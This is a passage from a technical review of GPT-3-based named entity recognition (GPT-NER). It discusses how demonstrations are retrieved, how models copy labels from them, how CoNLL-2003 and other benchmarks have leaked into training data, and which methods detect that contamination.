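The system writes a separate prompt for each entity type, so a CoNLL-2003 sentence needs four. The model, text-davinci-003, could take in only about 4,000 tokens, too few to describe and demonstrate every type at once. After an opening line in which the model calls itself an excellent linguist, a prompt for locations looks roughly like this:

```
The task is to label location entities in the given sentence.

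Input: Storms delayed the ferry from Dover to Calais
Output: Storms delayed the ferry from @@Dover## to @@Calais##

Input: Columbus is a city
Output:
```

GPT-3 has to copy the input sentence and put the markers @@ and ## around each location. For "Columbus is a city", the correct output is "@@Columbus## is a city". GPT-3 should return "Columbus is a sailor" unchanged.

On a sample of 100 test sentences, with 32 demonstrations, this output format gave an F1 of 92.68. Asking instead for each name with its position in the sentence gave 38.73, and asking for one tag per word gave 29.75, partly because GPT-3 often wrote the wrong number of tags.

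The demonstrations come from the training set. Wang, Sun and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them:

- at random
- by sentence-level similarity, where an encoder called SimCSE turns each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers) and the system picks the training sentences with the closest vectors
- by entity-level similarity, where a fine-tuned NER model produces a vector for each word in its context, and the system picks training sentences that contain the closest words.

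The third method exists because similar sentences may contain different kinds of names, or none. "He is a soldier" is close in meaning to "John is a soldier", but it doesn't help determine what kind of name "John" is.

Finally, GPT-3 checks its own answers, a step called self-verification. For example, it had marked "Hendrix" as a location in "Rare Hendrix song sells for $17". The system uses a second prompt to have GPT-3 answer yes or no to whether the word is a location entity, and drops the name if the answer is no. This prompt can be zero-shot or contain demonstrations, which the system again picks by entity-level similarity.

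The table gives F1 on the full test sets of CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes 5.0, a larger dataset with 18 types.

| Method | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, random demonstrations | 72.62 | 61.58 |
| GPT-3, sentence-level retrieval | 84.36 | 75.32 |
| GPT-3, entity-level retrieval | 89.97 | 81.73 |
| The same, with zero-shot verification | 90.62 | 82.08 |
| The same, with few-shot verification | 90.91 | 82.20 |
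| BERT, fine-tuned | 92.8 | 89.16 |
| Best fine-tuned system | 94.6 | 92.07 |

On CoNLL-2003, better demonstrations account for 17.4 of the 18.3 points between the first and fifth rows, and verification accounts for the other 0.9. Wang, Sun and colleagues call GPT-NER comparable to fully supervised systems. That is reasonable for CoNLL-2003, but on OntoNotes GPT-NER scored 7 points below BERT. On ACE2004, a dataset in which one name can contain another, it scored 74.2, against 88.7 for the best fine-tuned system. They attribute this gap partly to intricate annotation rules. For example, "the bodies of six people" counts as a person, and a few demonstrations are unlikely to convey that.

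With only two or four demonstrations, retrieving similar examples worked worse than choosing random ones. If a test sentence contained no organisation, its nearest neighbours usually contained none either, so the prompt usually didn't show GPT-3 how to mark one. In one such case, GPT-3 used a different format and wrote "Japan [Organization Entity] get lucky win". Scores kept rising as demonstrations were added, until the prompt was full.

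### The labels outside the prompt

GPT-NER could retrieve demonstrations from the whole CoNLL-2003 training set. The paper lists 14,987 training sentences containing 23,499 names, although the percentages in one of its experiments imply a pool of about 12,690 sentences. By either count, 32 demonstrations are well under 1% of the labelled sentences available. BERT was fine-tuned on the same set, so the table compares two ways of using thousands of labels, and fine-tuning did better.

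Some examples in the pool are very similar to test sentences. For the dateline "AL-AIN, United Arab Emirates 1996-12-06", sentence-level retrieval returned eight other datelines, including "Dubai 1996-08-26" and "Baghdad 1996-08-24", each with its location marked, which left the language model little to work out.

Entity-level retrieval raises a more serious problem, because it depends on a model that can already do NER. GPT-NER describes the search in two ways. In the main text, every word in the test sentence serves as a query. In the illustration, the fine-tuned tagger first finds the names in the test sentence and assigns their types. For the sentence "Obama lives in Washington", the location prompt then gets the neighbours of "Washington" only. If the system works as illustrated, the tagger has already labelled the names before GPT-3 is prompted, and those labels determine which demonstrations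 GPT-3 receives. Even if every word is a query, the vectors come from a network trained to tell locations from people, so a word's nearest neighbours will tend to have the right type.

GPT-NER's tagger may even be better at the task than the full system. Fine-tuned BERT alone scores 92.8, and the full system scored 90.91, so if the tagger is about as good as BERT, using its predictions directly would have worked better. The sentence-level result of 84.36 is therefore a better guide to what GPT-3 can do with retrieved examples, because it relies on SimCSE, a general measure of text similarity that needs no NER labels.

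### A "zero-shot" score of 89.97

A later paper, *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (Zhan, Wang and Huang, 2026), leaves out the role of these labels. It compares three GPT-NER scores with those of its own fine-tuned models, which reach about 93 to 94 on CoNLL-2003. It lists the GPT-NER score of 89.97 as zero-shot ("ZS"), 90.62 as zero-shot with verification, and 90.91 as few-shot with verification.

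In the original paper, "zero-shot" and "few-shot" describe only the verification prompt. All three scores come from entity-level retrieval, with demonstrations in the main prompt. A reader of the 2026 table would wrongly conclude that GPT-3 nearly matched BERT without seeing any examples, and that examples added about one point. Even replacing the retrieved demonstrations with random ones lowered the score by 17 points.

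Reporting three numbers instead of one label would prevent this mistake: the number of demonstrations in each prompt, the number of labelled examples the retriever could search, and the number used to train it. The score of 89.97 was obtained with at most a few dozen demonstrations per prompt, more than 12,000 searchable examples, and probably about as many training examples for the retriever.

### Answering without a language model

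A retrieval baseline predicts a label from the same labelled examples without a language model. If three of the five reviews most similar to a new film review are labelled positive and two are labelled negative, a majority vote gives "positive".

For NER, the baseline has to find names as well as label them. It can label any phrase in the test sentence that is labelled as a name in a retrieved sentence, or it can classify each word by a vote among the most similar labelled words. It can also skip retrieval and match the text against a list of every name in the training set. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's 2003 baseline does this, taking the longest match where several names overlap. It had an F1 of 59.61 on English (precision 71.91, recall 50.90) but only 30.30 on German, so researchers have to compute this baseline separately for each dataset.

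The 2003 competition also gives some idea of how well nearest-neighbour methods can perform. Two of the sixteen systems used memory-based learning, which stores the training examples and labels each new word according to the most similar stored cases. They scored 76.97 and 78.20 on English. Both also used lists of known names and unlabelled text, so they were not pure nearest-neighbour baselines. They beat GPT-3 with random demonstrations by 4 to 6 points, but GPT-3 with sentence-level retrieval beat the better of them by 6.

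### Names that the pool already contains

A tagger can get many names right on this test by memorising them, because so many also occur in the training data. Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020), in *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, sorted the test names by novelty and scored trained taggers on each group. The table shows results for a tagger that uses BERT's representations and was trained on CoNLL-2003. The last column is its F1 on OntoNotes, which covers broadcasts, telephone calls and web text as well as news.

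| Name in the test set | Share of CoNLL-2003 test | F1 on CoNLL-2003 | F1 on OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurs in training with the same type | 52% | 95.7 | 95.1 |
| Shares a word with a training name of that type | 20% | 88.8 | 82.9 |
| New | 28% | 82.2 | 73.5 |

The first share explains the recall of the 2003 lookup rule, which found 50.9% of the names. The training data contains 82% of the test's location names but only 14% of its person names, so a system can do well on location names largely by memorising them.

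These figures put a lower limit on what GPT-3 must have done beyond looking up names. If s is the share of test names that the pool contains and R is the system's overall recall, then its recall on the remaining names is at least

(R − s) / (1 − s)

With sentence-level retrieval, GPT-3's recall was 88.0%. If the pool contains 52% of the names in the same form and type (s = 52%), recall on the remaining names was at least 75%. Counting partial matches as known raises s to 72%, and recall on completely new names was then at least 57%. Both limits assume that the system found every known name, so the true figures are probably higher.

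A system that only copies stored names would find none of these, so GPT-3 contributed something. But the calculation does not show that GPT-3 learned to find them from the demonstrations. Its pretraining data included text about many of the people and organisations, and the model may already have been able to do NER.

### When models copy an answer

A demonstration can also give away the answer when the task is to label a whole text. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme case in *Z-ICL*. They included the product review to be labelled among the demonstrations, with either the correct or the wrong label, and counted how often the model repeated that label.

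| Model | Repeated a correct label | Repeated a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 90.8% | 73.9% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion weights | 94.2% | 81.7% |

Wrong labels are better evidence of copying, because a model can give a correct label simply by knowing the answer. With ordinary demonstrations, GPT-J classified about 84% of these reviews correctly, so it chose the wrong label about 16% of the time. When the demonstrations included the same review with the wrong label, it chose that label 74% of the time.

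Examples that are merely similar have a weaker effect of the same kind. Giving GPT-J random labels made little difference to its accuracy when the demonstrations were chosen at random, but made it much less accurate when they were the nearest neighbours of the test review. Models can also use labels in ways other than copying. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models can partly adapt to consistently replaced labels.

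Lyu and colleagues also built demonstrations by giving random labels to sentences from unlabelled text. With the sentences most similar to the test input, GPT-J averaged 58.5% on six datasets, below the 61.0% it managed with no demonstrations. To make copying harder, they then replaced each sentence with the one beside it in the original text, and each label with a synonym, such as "good" for "great". The average rose to 65.8%, not far below the 67.9% that GPT-J reached with properly labelled examples. Apparently, most of the benefit came from the subject matter and layout of the demonstrations, and copying had lowered the scores.

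Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that is bad at copying can still learn from demonstrations. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, they trained two models with 1 billion weights on the same text. For one of them, HAPAX, they removed the training signal wherever a token completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same passage. This affected 31.7% of all tokens, and HAPAX became 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences.

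The researchers then gave both models five demonstrations for each of 34 tasks that call for an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. HAPAX averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so a demonstration often happened to contain the right one. When the researchers left out such demonstrations, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% while HAPAX scored 22.1%. Roughly a quarter of the ordinary model's accuracy depended on the answer being in the prompt.

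The drop may exaggerate how much the ordinary model relies on copying. If a task has only a few possible answers, leaving out the right one means that every demonstration points to a wrong one. The models were also small and scored low. Still, HAPAX is good evidence that in-context learning does not depend entirely on copying. GPT-NER does need some copying, because its output has to reproduce the test sentence word for word, and HAPAX generally did worse than the ordinary model on tasks where the answer was in the prompt.

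*Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) studied a method between prompting and fine-tuning, in which a model trains on prompts that contain demonstrations. The main task was translation. Models trained only with similar demonstrations usually did relatively poorly when the test input had no close neighbours, and copied slightly more. Models trained with random demonstrations gained almost nothing from a closely related example in the prompt. Training with a mixture of similar and random demonstrations largely avoided both problems.

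Malu and colleagues' test for copying would also work on ordinary prompted models. They put a paraphrase of the test input among the demonstrations, then shuffled the outputs so that none belonged to its input. A model that looks for the most similar example should give the output now attached to the paraphrase, while one that copies blindly may give any of the others. The test counts only the second behaviour as blind copying, but a nearest-neighbour baseline does the first. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model does more than retrieval.

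### Retrievers that know the task

Choosing demonstrations by similarity was already established before GPT-NER. Lyu and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues (2021) with retrieving the training examples nearest to each test input, and Rubin and colleagues with training a retriever to pick examples that improve the model's answers. That retriever learned how useful each example was from a language model's output probabilities. A retriever of this kind uses labelled data from the task before anyone writes a prompt.

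Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, added a second language model to the search. For each test input, they took the 20 nearest training examples and used a "decision model", which gives probabilities for yes-or-no questions, to estimate whether each example would be useful. With eight demonstrations, this raised average accuracy on five classification datasets by 3.3 to 6.3 points over nearest-neighbour retrieval alone.

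The two decision models had 4 billion and 9 billion weights, while the models that produced the answers had 1 billion and 1.7 billion. Each decision model also received the test input and the label of each candidate example, so it could favour examples with the label it predicted for that input. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model solving the task and conveying its answer through the demonstrations it chose, as GPT-NER's tagger could.

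### The same pool and retriever, with and without the model

A researcher can measure what the language model adds by keeping the same pool and retriever but replacing the model with a copying rule. In a hypothetical test on locations, with one retrieved example per sentence, the rule marks any word in the sentence that is marked as a location in the example.

| Test sentence | Retrieved example | Marked in the example | Copying rule | Model |
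|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, 6 December | Oslo, 26 August | Oslo | Oslo | Oslo |
| Germany bought sheep from Wales | Germany bought beef from France | Germany, France | Germany | Germany, Wales |
| Jordan scored twice | Jordan signed the treaty | Jordan | Jordan | Jordan |
| Rain closed the port of Aden | Snow closed the port of Riga | Riga | nothing | Aden |

The correct locations are Oslo, Germany, Wales and Aden. Jordan is not a location here because it is the name of the person who scored. Suppose the researcher also runs the model with random demonstrations, and it marks Oslo, Germany and Wales as locations, misses Aden and correctly leaves Jordan unmarked.

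| System | Correct | Wrong | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rule, retrieved examples | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Model, random examples | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Model, retrieved examples | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |

Given the same retrieved examples, the model scores 0.32 higher than the copying rule. Retrieval improves the model's score by only 0.03, because it helps with one name and causes an error on another. The model marks Jordan only after reading an example that marks Jordan, so it probably copied. It finds Aden after reading about the port of Riga, which hints at the answer but doesn't contain it. A further run with no demonstrations would measure what the model could already do.

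The published GPT-NER scores allow only part of this comparison. Sentence-level retrieval raised GPT-3's F1 by about 12 points over random demonstrations. The lookup rule's score of 59.61 can roughly stand in for the copying rule's, but the lookup rule uses every name in the training set, whereas GPT-3 saw only the retrieved sentences. For entity-level retrieval, the right baseline is the tagger's own predictions, because removing GPT-3 leaves the tagger.

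GPT-3's own contribution is clearer in an experiment with little labelled data. Wang, Sun and colleagues used only random and sentence-level retrieval for this experiment. With a pool of eight labelled sentences, GPT-NER reached an F1 of about 60, roughly what the lookup rule gets from the entire training set. A leading supervised system scored about 0 when trained on the same eight sentences. GPT-NER was still far ahead with 100 sentences. Once the pool reached about a tenth of the training set, more data helped the supervised system much more than it helped GPT-3.

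This is the opposite of the 2022 result on biomedical names, where the small fine-tuned models did better with 100 examples. The two studies used different versions of GPT-3, different kinds of text and different supervised systems, and any of these could explain the difference in results.

Eight sentences contain very few of the test's names, so copying cannot explain a score of 60. Most of the ability must have come from GPT-3's earlier training. By 2023, CoNLL-2003 had been public for twenty years, so that training may have included the test.

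## ChatGPT and the leaked CoNLL-2003 data: contamination of tests and tasks

Outsiders cannot search GPT-3's training data for CoNLL-2003, but they can prompt a model to reproduce the dataset. In *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?*, published about six months after ChatGPT's release, Sainz, Campos and colleagues asked it for the first examples in the CoNLL-2003 training data. ChatGPT returned the real opening sentence, "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb", with the correct label on every name. It also gave the reporter's name and the dateline that follow.

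Sainz and colleagues report that ChatGPT could also generate the development and test data, including annotation errors such as "China" labelled as a person. A model that worked out the labels itself would be unlikely to make that mistake, so the errors are better evidence of memorisation than the correct labels are. However, the researchers showed only the output for the training data, and people probably quote a dataset's first sentence more than any other. The researchers also searched ROOTS, the public text collection used to train the language model BLOOM, and the only part of CoNLL-2003 they found was the first sentence with its labels.

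In a follow-up paper, *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) got the same opening lines from the code-writing models WizardCoder and GitHub Copilot. Copilot's output continued into the next sentence. According to the paper, all three models had trained on material from GitHub, where people have uploaded the dataset several times. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, point out that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, also hosts a copy, although the licence prohibits it.

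By then, at least three papers had tested ChatGPT or Codex, an OpenAI code model, on CoNLL-2003 in zero-shot or few-shot settings: *Zero-Shot Information Extraction via Chatting with ChatGPT*, *Evaluating ChatGPT's Information Extraction Capabilities* and *CodeIE*. ChatGPT's F1 was almost 9 points higher in the second paper (May 2023) than in the first (February 2023), and nobody outside OpenAI knew why. The leak casts doubt on all three papers' claims about transfer, but it does not show how many of the models' answers came from memory. The same is true of GPT-NER, which used a related model that Sainz and colleagues did not test.

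### What a model may have seen

The follow-up paper distinguishes contamination by raw text, by annotation guidelines and by labelled examples. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) adds a broader kind, in which the training data contains any labelled examples of the task.

| What the model trained on | Example | Claim it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| The test's text without labels | Wikipedia, the source of the NER dataset MultiCoNER 2 | The inputs are new |
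| The annotation guidelines | The public guidelines for ACE05, an NER dataset that requires a paid licence | The model knows only the rules in the prompt |
| Labelled training or development examples | CoNLL-2003 training sentences with their tags | The score is zero-shot or few-shot |
| Labelled test examples | CoNLL-2003 test sentences with their tags | The score measures ability |
| Other labelled examples of the task | Another NER dataset, perhaps with overlapping entity types | The task is new |

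Even raw text can contain part of the answer. Links in Wikipedia articles show where many names begin and end, which is half of what an NER system has to find. In news summarisation, raw text can contain the whole answer, because a model trained on the original CNN and Daily Mail web pages may have processed each article together with its reference summary.

Contamination can also happen after pretraining. OpenAI said it trained GPT-4 on parts of the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, so GPT-4's GSM8K score is not comparable with another model's zero-shot score. Researchers can also leak a test by running it on a commercial model, if the company later trains on what users send. Li and Flanigan suspect that this happened with a dataset of central bank statements, which its creators had tested on GPT-3 before publishing it.

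### Old and new datasets compared

If task contamination matters, a model should do better on datasets that were public when its developers collected the training data. Li and Flanigan tested this on 12 models released between 2020 and 2023: five versions of GPT-3, up to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and seven open models with 6 to 7 billion weights. They used nine classification datasets from before 2021, including RTE, and seven from 2021 to 2023, including one on metaphors in headlines and one on statements in legal wills.

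They counted how often a model beat the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of giving every example the most common label (52.7% on RTE, for example). Of the 192 combinations of 12 models and 16 datasets, 136 had a dataset released before the model's data collection and 56 had one released afterwards. Without demonstrations, models beat the baseline in 67 of the 136 earlier combinations but only 7 of the 56 later ones. The difference was statistically significant both with and without demonstrations.

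The newer datasets might simply have been harder. To guard against this, Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be difficult for language models and checked how well fine-tuned models did on the rest. Their accuracy had no relationship with release year (R² = 0.001). This check is useful, but a task can be easy to learn from thousands of examples and still be hard to convey in a short prompt. Deciding whether a central bank statement is "hawkish" or "dovish" may be such a task.

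Li and Flanigan also asked each model to produce training examples for each task. The models produced none in 51 of the later combinations of model and task, and in only one of those 51 did the model beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin, with or without demonstrations. They concluded that models rarely do better than the baseline on classification tasks when contamination is impossible.

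That conclusion is too strong, because the check for examples tends to exclude the best models. A generated example counted as evidence of contamination even if it matched nothing in the dataset, and a capable model can invent a plausible example from a description of the task. The check removed five combinations, all involving the three newest versions of GPT-3, which account for only seven of the remaining 51.

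Many of the other models probably failed because they did not give a valid answer. Vicuna, an open model, scored 8.7% on headline metaphors, a task with two possible answers, where random guessing would score about 50%. On an old dataset of film reviews, the original GPT-3 scored 0.3% without demonstrations and 91.7% with them. A low score from such a model is weak evidence that it could not do the task.

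Three further pieces of evidence are suggestive but have other possible explanations:

- **Changes between versions of GPT-3.** Li and Flanigan found that text-davinci-002 did better than text-davinci-001 on the older datasets but worse on the newer ones, and took this as a sign that its tuning had covered the older ones. But the decline depends on the prompt. Without demonstrations, scores fell on five of the seven newer datasets, while with demonstrations they rose on five of the seven.
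- **Examples in public tuning data.** Alpaca and Vicuna are both fine-tuned versions of LLaMA. Alpaca's tuning data contained eight examples of classifying sentiment, and its accuracy on film reviews was 14.6 points above LLaMA's. But it also gained 24.2 points on a task for which the search found no examples.
- **Memorised database queries.** Spider is a dataset in which the model turns a question into a database query. Li and Flanigan counted how many of its queries each model reproduced exactly without being told the names of the tables. Across models, this count had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the task.

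The Spider result is good evidence of memorisation, because a model is unlikely to guess the exact table names. It is much weaker evidence that memorisation caused the higher accuracy. Newer and larger models tend to remember more text and write better queries, which would produce the same correlation. Li and Flanigan acknowledged they could not determine how much of the improvement came from contamination.

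Comparing datasets by date has the same weakness throughout the study, since the older and newer datasets also differ in subject and style. The models tested are also old now, and prompted models from 2026 do much better than a trivial rule on newly labelled data such as PrionNER. But those labels are for a familiar task, so the scores are not evidence against task contamination.

### Training on the test task

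A model can gain an advantage on a test without having seen any of its questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training, such as adding instruction data to pretraining or choosing the mix of pretraining text by how well it raises benchmark scores. Leaking test questions breaks the rules of evaluation, but developers may have good reasons to train a model on the kind of work people will test it on.

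The researchers compared 56 models, with 70 million to 70 billion weights, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, about when developers began to report such practices. To separate this difference from the effect of more computing power, they fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

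where A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to beat chance, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one that used the same amount of computation. The advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They propose giving all models the same training before comparing them. For MMLU, they fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, on about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap shrank to about half a point on both tests, a difference that is not statistically significant.

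Memorised test questions could also have produced the original gap, so the researchers changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual format, the researchers compute the probability of each possible answer separately and take the most probable as the model's choice. In the new format, the prompt lists all the options and the model picks one.

| Test and format | Gap between newer and older models, in points | Gap after equal training |
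|---|---|---|
| ARC, usual format | 0.1 | – |
| ARC, options listed | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, usual format | 1.2 | – |
| HellaSwag, options listed | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The questions were the same in both formats, so if newer models had memorised the answers, they should have had an advantage in the usual format as well. More likely, they had become better at multiple-choice questions in general. MMLU showed the reverse pattern, as its gap almost disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options.

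Fine-tuning every model equally on NER before a test makes comparisons between them fairer and would show which one is the best starting point for an NER system. However, the test could not then show transfer, meaning whether the models could do NER without that training. Equal training also does not correct for leaked answers, which a model may still have memorised.

### How researchers look for contamination

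No single method can detect every kind of contamination.

| Method | What it requires | What a positive result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data | Public training data | The text was in the data | Paraphrased, translated or reformatted copies |
| Asking for a dataset's examples | A model that follows instructions | The model can recite them | Examples it learned from but does not recite |
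| Guided completion | The same, plus the dataset | The model can finish examples drawn at random | The same |
| Membership tests | Usually token probabilities | The text is unusually familiar to the model | Text it saw only once or a few times |
| Dating | Reliable dates | Scores are lower on newer tests | Leaks after the stated date, for example through users |
| CoDeC | Token probabilities | The model is specialised in this kind of data | General practice at the task |

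When the training data is public, searching it gives the most direct evidence of contamination. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) pools 566 findings, some of them negative, that 23 contributors reported from searches and other methods. It lists XSum as present in C4 and the Pile, two widely used collections of training text, and it lists GPT-3.5 as contaminated with CoNLL-2003, XSum and SAMSum. But the report counts any overlap above 0% as contamination, so a listing alone doesn't mean that a score is worthless.

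Golchin and Surdeanu consider it unreliable to ask a model for a dataset's first examples, because the request covers little of the dataset and the model may refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. Their own method, guided completion, gives the model the dataset's name and the beginning of a random example to finish. They test ten examples from each part of a dataset and count that part as contaminated if the model completes one exactly or two almost exactly. They use GPT-4 to judge the matches.

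They illustrate this with WNLI, a natural language inference dataset. The first sentence of the example ends with "It waited at the top", where "it" is a cat. When the prompt named the dataset, GPT-4 reproduced the second sentence exactly: "The cat waited at the top." Without the name, it gave a longer paraphrase. GPT-4 could easily have written the exact sentence without having seen it, though, so a single short match is weak evidence of contamination.

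Across seven datasets and two models, the method agreed with human experts in 92% to 100% of cases, and it flagged GPT-4 as contaminated with XSum, WNLI and a set of news articles. The experts did not know what was in the training data either, so these percentages measure agreement on whether the completions matched. A better check was to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on examples from three datasets that the method had not flagged, after which the method detected all three.

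Membership tests use the model's probabilities, on the theory that a text from the training data should surprise the model less. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, measured how well this works on a model with 8 billion weights whose developers had deliberately planted test questions in its training data. They report AUROC, the probability that a planted question gets a higher score than one the model never saw. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results of four standard membership tests on three benchmarks:

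| Copies in the training data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52–0.56 |
| 16 | 0.66–0.79 |
| 64 or 256 | 0.98–1.00 |

For a question that had occurred once, the tests were barely better than tossing a coin.

Comparing a model's results on older and newer test questions requires no access to its probabilities or training data. Sainz and colleagues cite an early example from March 2023, when the programmer Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Researchers can also keep writing new tests. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) ranks models on separate test sets labelled 2025a and 2026a. New questions help with contamination by test examples, but not with overtraining on the tasks in a test, which the paper treats as a separate problem.

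### CoDeC: using demonstrations to detect training data

The newest of these methods uses in-context learning. In *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) observe that an example from an unfamiliar dataset usually makes the next one easier for a model to predict, because it shows the dataset's style, vocabulary and layout. If the model was trained on the dataset, it has already learned these features, so the example helps less and may even interfere with what the model has memorised.

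Their method, CoDeC, measures the average log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of an example x, first alone and then after another example from the same dataset. The change is

Δ(x) = log-probability with the other example − log-probability without it

The contamination score is the percentage of examples for which Δ(x) is negative. If adding an example makes the model less confident on 850 of 1,000 items, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence, and anything in between as unclear.

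They tested CoDeC on 13 models with public training data, using datasets known to be in that data and others published later. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% to 89.6% for three standard membership tests. This figure is for whole datasets, so it is not comparable with Wei and colleagues' results for single questions. Most of the known training sets were large collections, such as Wikipedia or GitHub, which are probably easier to detect than a small test set that leaked once.

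A high score does not prove that the model trained on the dataset, since training on very similar data has the same effect. Very varied datasets can also score as high as 60% without contamination, so Zawalski and colleagues recommend comparing several models on the same data. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset. Its chat training had left it poor at predicting ordinary text, and it kept predicting the end of the passage and the start of a reply.

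A low CoDeC score is also limited as evidence that a task is unseen. Fine-tuning a model on MMLU raised its CoDeC scores on other question-answering tests only slightly, leaving them far below the 80% threshold. CoDeC could therefore fail to detect extensive training on the same task with other datasets, which is the kind of contamination that matters most for a claim about an unseen task.

### Why a negative result proves little

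Li and Flanigan found that searching a model's tuning data and asking the model for examples each missed contamination that the other method detected. They found sentiment examples by searching Alpaca's tuning data, but Alpaca did not produce them when asked. Vicuna did produce examples of judging sentiment in political news, but Li and Flanigan could not count such examples in its tuning data because the examples had no distinctive wording to search for.

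A simple calculation shows how little a method like this can rule out. Suppose half of all tests have leaked into a model's training data, and a method detects 30% of the leaks without ever raising a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that the test leaked is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 0.41

The negative result has lowered the probability only from 50% to 41%.

Sainz and colleagues speculate that undetectable contamination may be harmless, because a model that cannot recite a test may gain no advantage from having seen it. The idea is more plausible for leaked test answers than for task contamination, since a model can learn to do NER from thousands of labelled sentences without remembering any of them.

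### How much contamination raises scores

Recent experiments suggest that a few leaked copies of a test may make little difference to a model's score. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Models scored about the same with 10 copies or fewer as with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped close to the maximum.

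The contaminated models had learned answers rather than mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to nearly zero, the same as for the uncontaminated models. Randomness in the output also removed much of the advantage. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 1 cut scores at high contamination by a factor of up to 40. Further training on new text weakened the effect too, and the researchers cite earlier work that found the same for multiple-choice tests.

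These models were small, with at most 344 million weights, and could not solve the problems without having seen them. A larger model that can already do part of a task might benefit from fewer copies of the test. But the contamination was extreme. The MATH test has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies equal about 2% of the roughly 7 billion tokens the largest model trained on. A single leaked benchmark is a far smaller share of the trillions of tokens in a modern training set.

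Even one copy made the test solutions easier for the models to predict than the researchers estimated any amount of clean training could. Contamination can therefore show up in a model's probabilities before it affects the score.

Evidence from larger models also suggests that leaked test answers are often not the main problem. Zawalski and colleagues applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models on widely used benchmarks. Most models scored well below the range that indicates strong contamination, and the largest generally scored very low. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues likewise concluded that training on the test task may matter more than leaked data. When they trained older models on the task, accuracy rose by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K.

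Developers could correct for leaks if they planned ahead. Wei and colleagues propose deliberately adding some test questions to the training data and recording which ones, so that the developer can learn how the model's probabilities differ between questions it was trained on and questions it was not. As few as 10 added questions were enough to calibrate the simplest predictors.

One version of the correction replaces each result with

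p × q + (1 − p) × y

where p is the estimated probability that the question leaked, q is the probability that the model would have answered it correctly anyway, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model answers correctly but p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, the answer counts as 0.44 instead of 1. In practice, q has to come from another model's estimate of how hard the question is, and it matters most when the hardest questions are the ones that leaked. Outsiders cannot use this method on a finished model, because they cannot add anything to its training data.

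None of these experiments measured the effect on NER. Schaeffer and colleagues found that memorised solutions were easier to reproduce when they were short, so a leak could do more harm in NER, where the answer is a few tags for one sentence, than in tasks with longer answers. CleanCoNLL, a corrected version of CoNLL-2003, allows a partial check for memorisation, because a model that reproduces the old labels from memory will repeat their errors.

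## Zero-shot entity recognisers and overlapping entity types

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a commercial model has trained on NER. Some researchers avoid this uncertainty by deliberately training a model on NER, often with thousands of entity types, and then testing it on new datasets without further training. They call this zero-shot NER. Since the model has already trained on the task, "zero-shot" here means that the datasets and entity types are new. Where the training data is public, anyone can check this for the entity types, and many of them also appear in the training data.

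### Three general recognisers

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *UniversalNER*, used ChatGPT to annotate 50,000 passages from the Pile, prompting it to list every entity and its type without a preset list of types. After cleaning, they had 45,889 passages and 13,020 type names, including "person", "immune response" and "pokemon". The most common 1% of types accounted for 74% of the mentions. They then fine-tuned LLaMA to list the entities of one type at a time in response to questions such as "What describes person in the text?"

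ChatGPT had listed only the entity types present in each text, so the researchers added questions about absent types, with an empty list as the correct answer. Without these questions, the 7-billion-weight model's average F1 on seven test sets fell from 53.4 to 31.5. A large part of the task was again recognising when to give an empty answer, which GPT-3 had failed to do on disease names.

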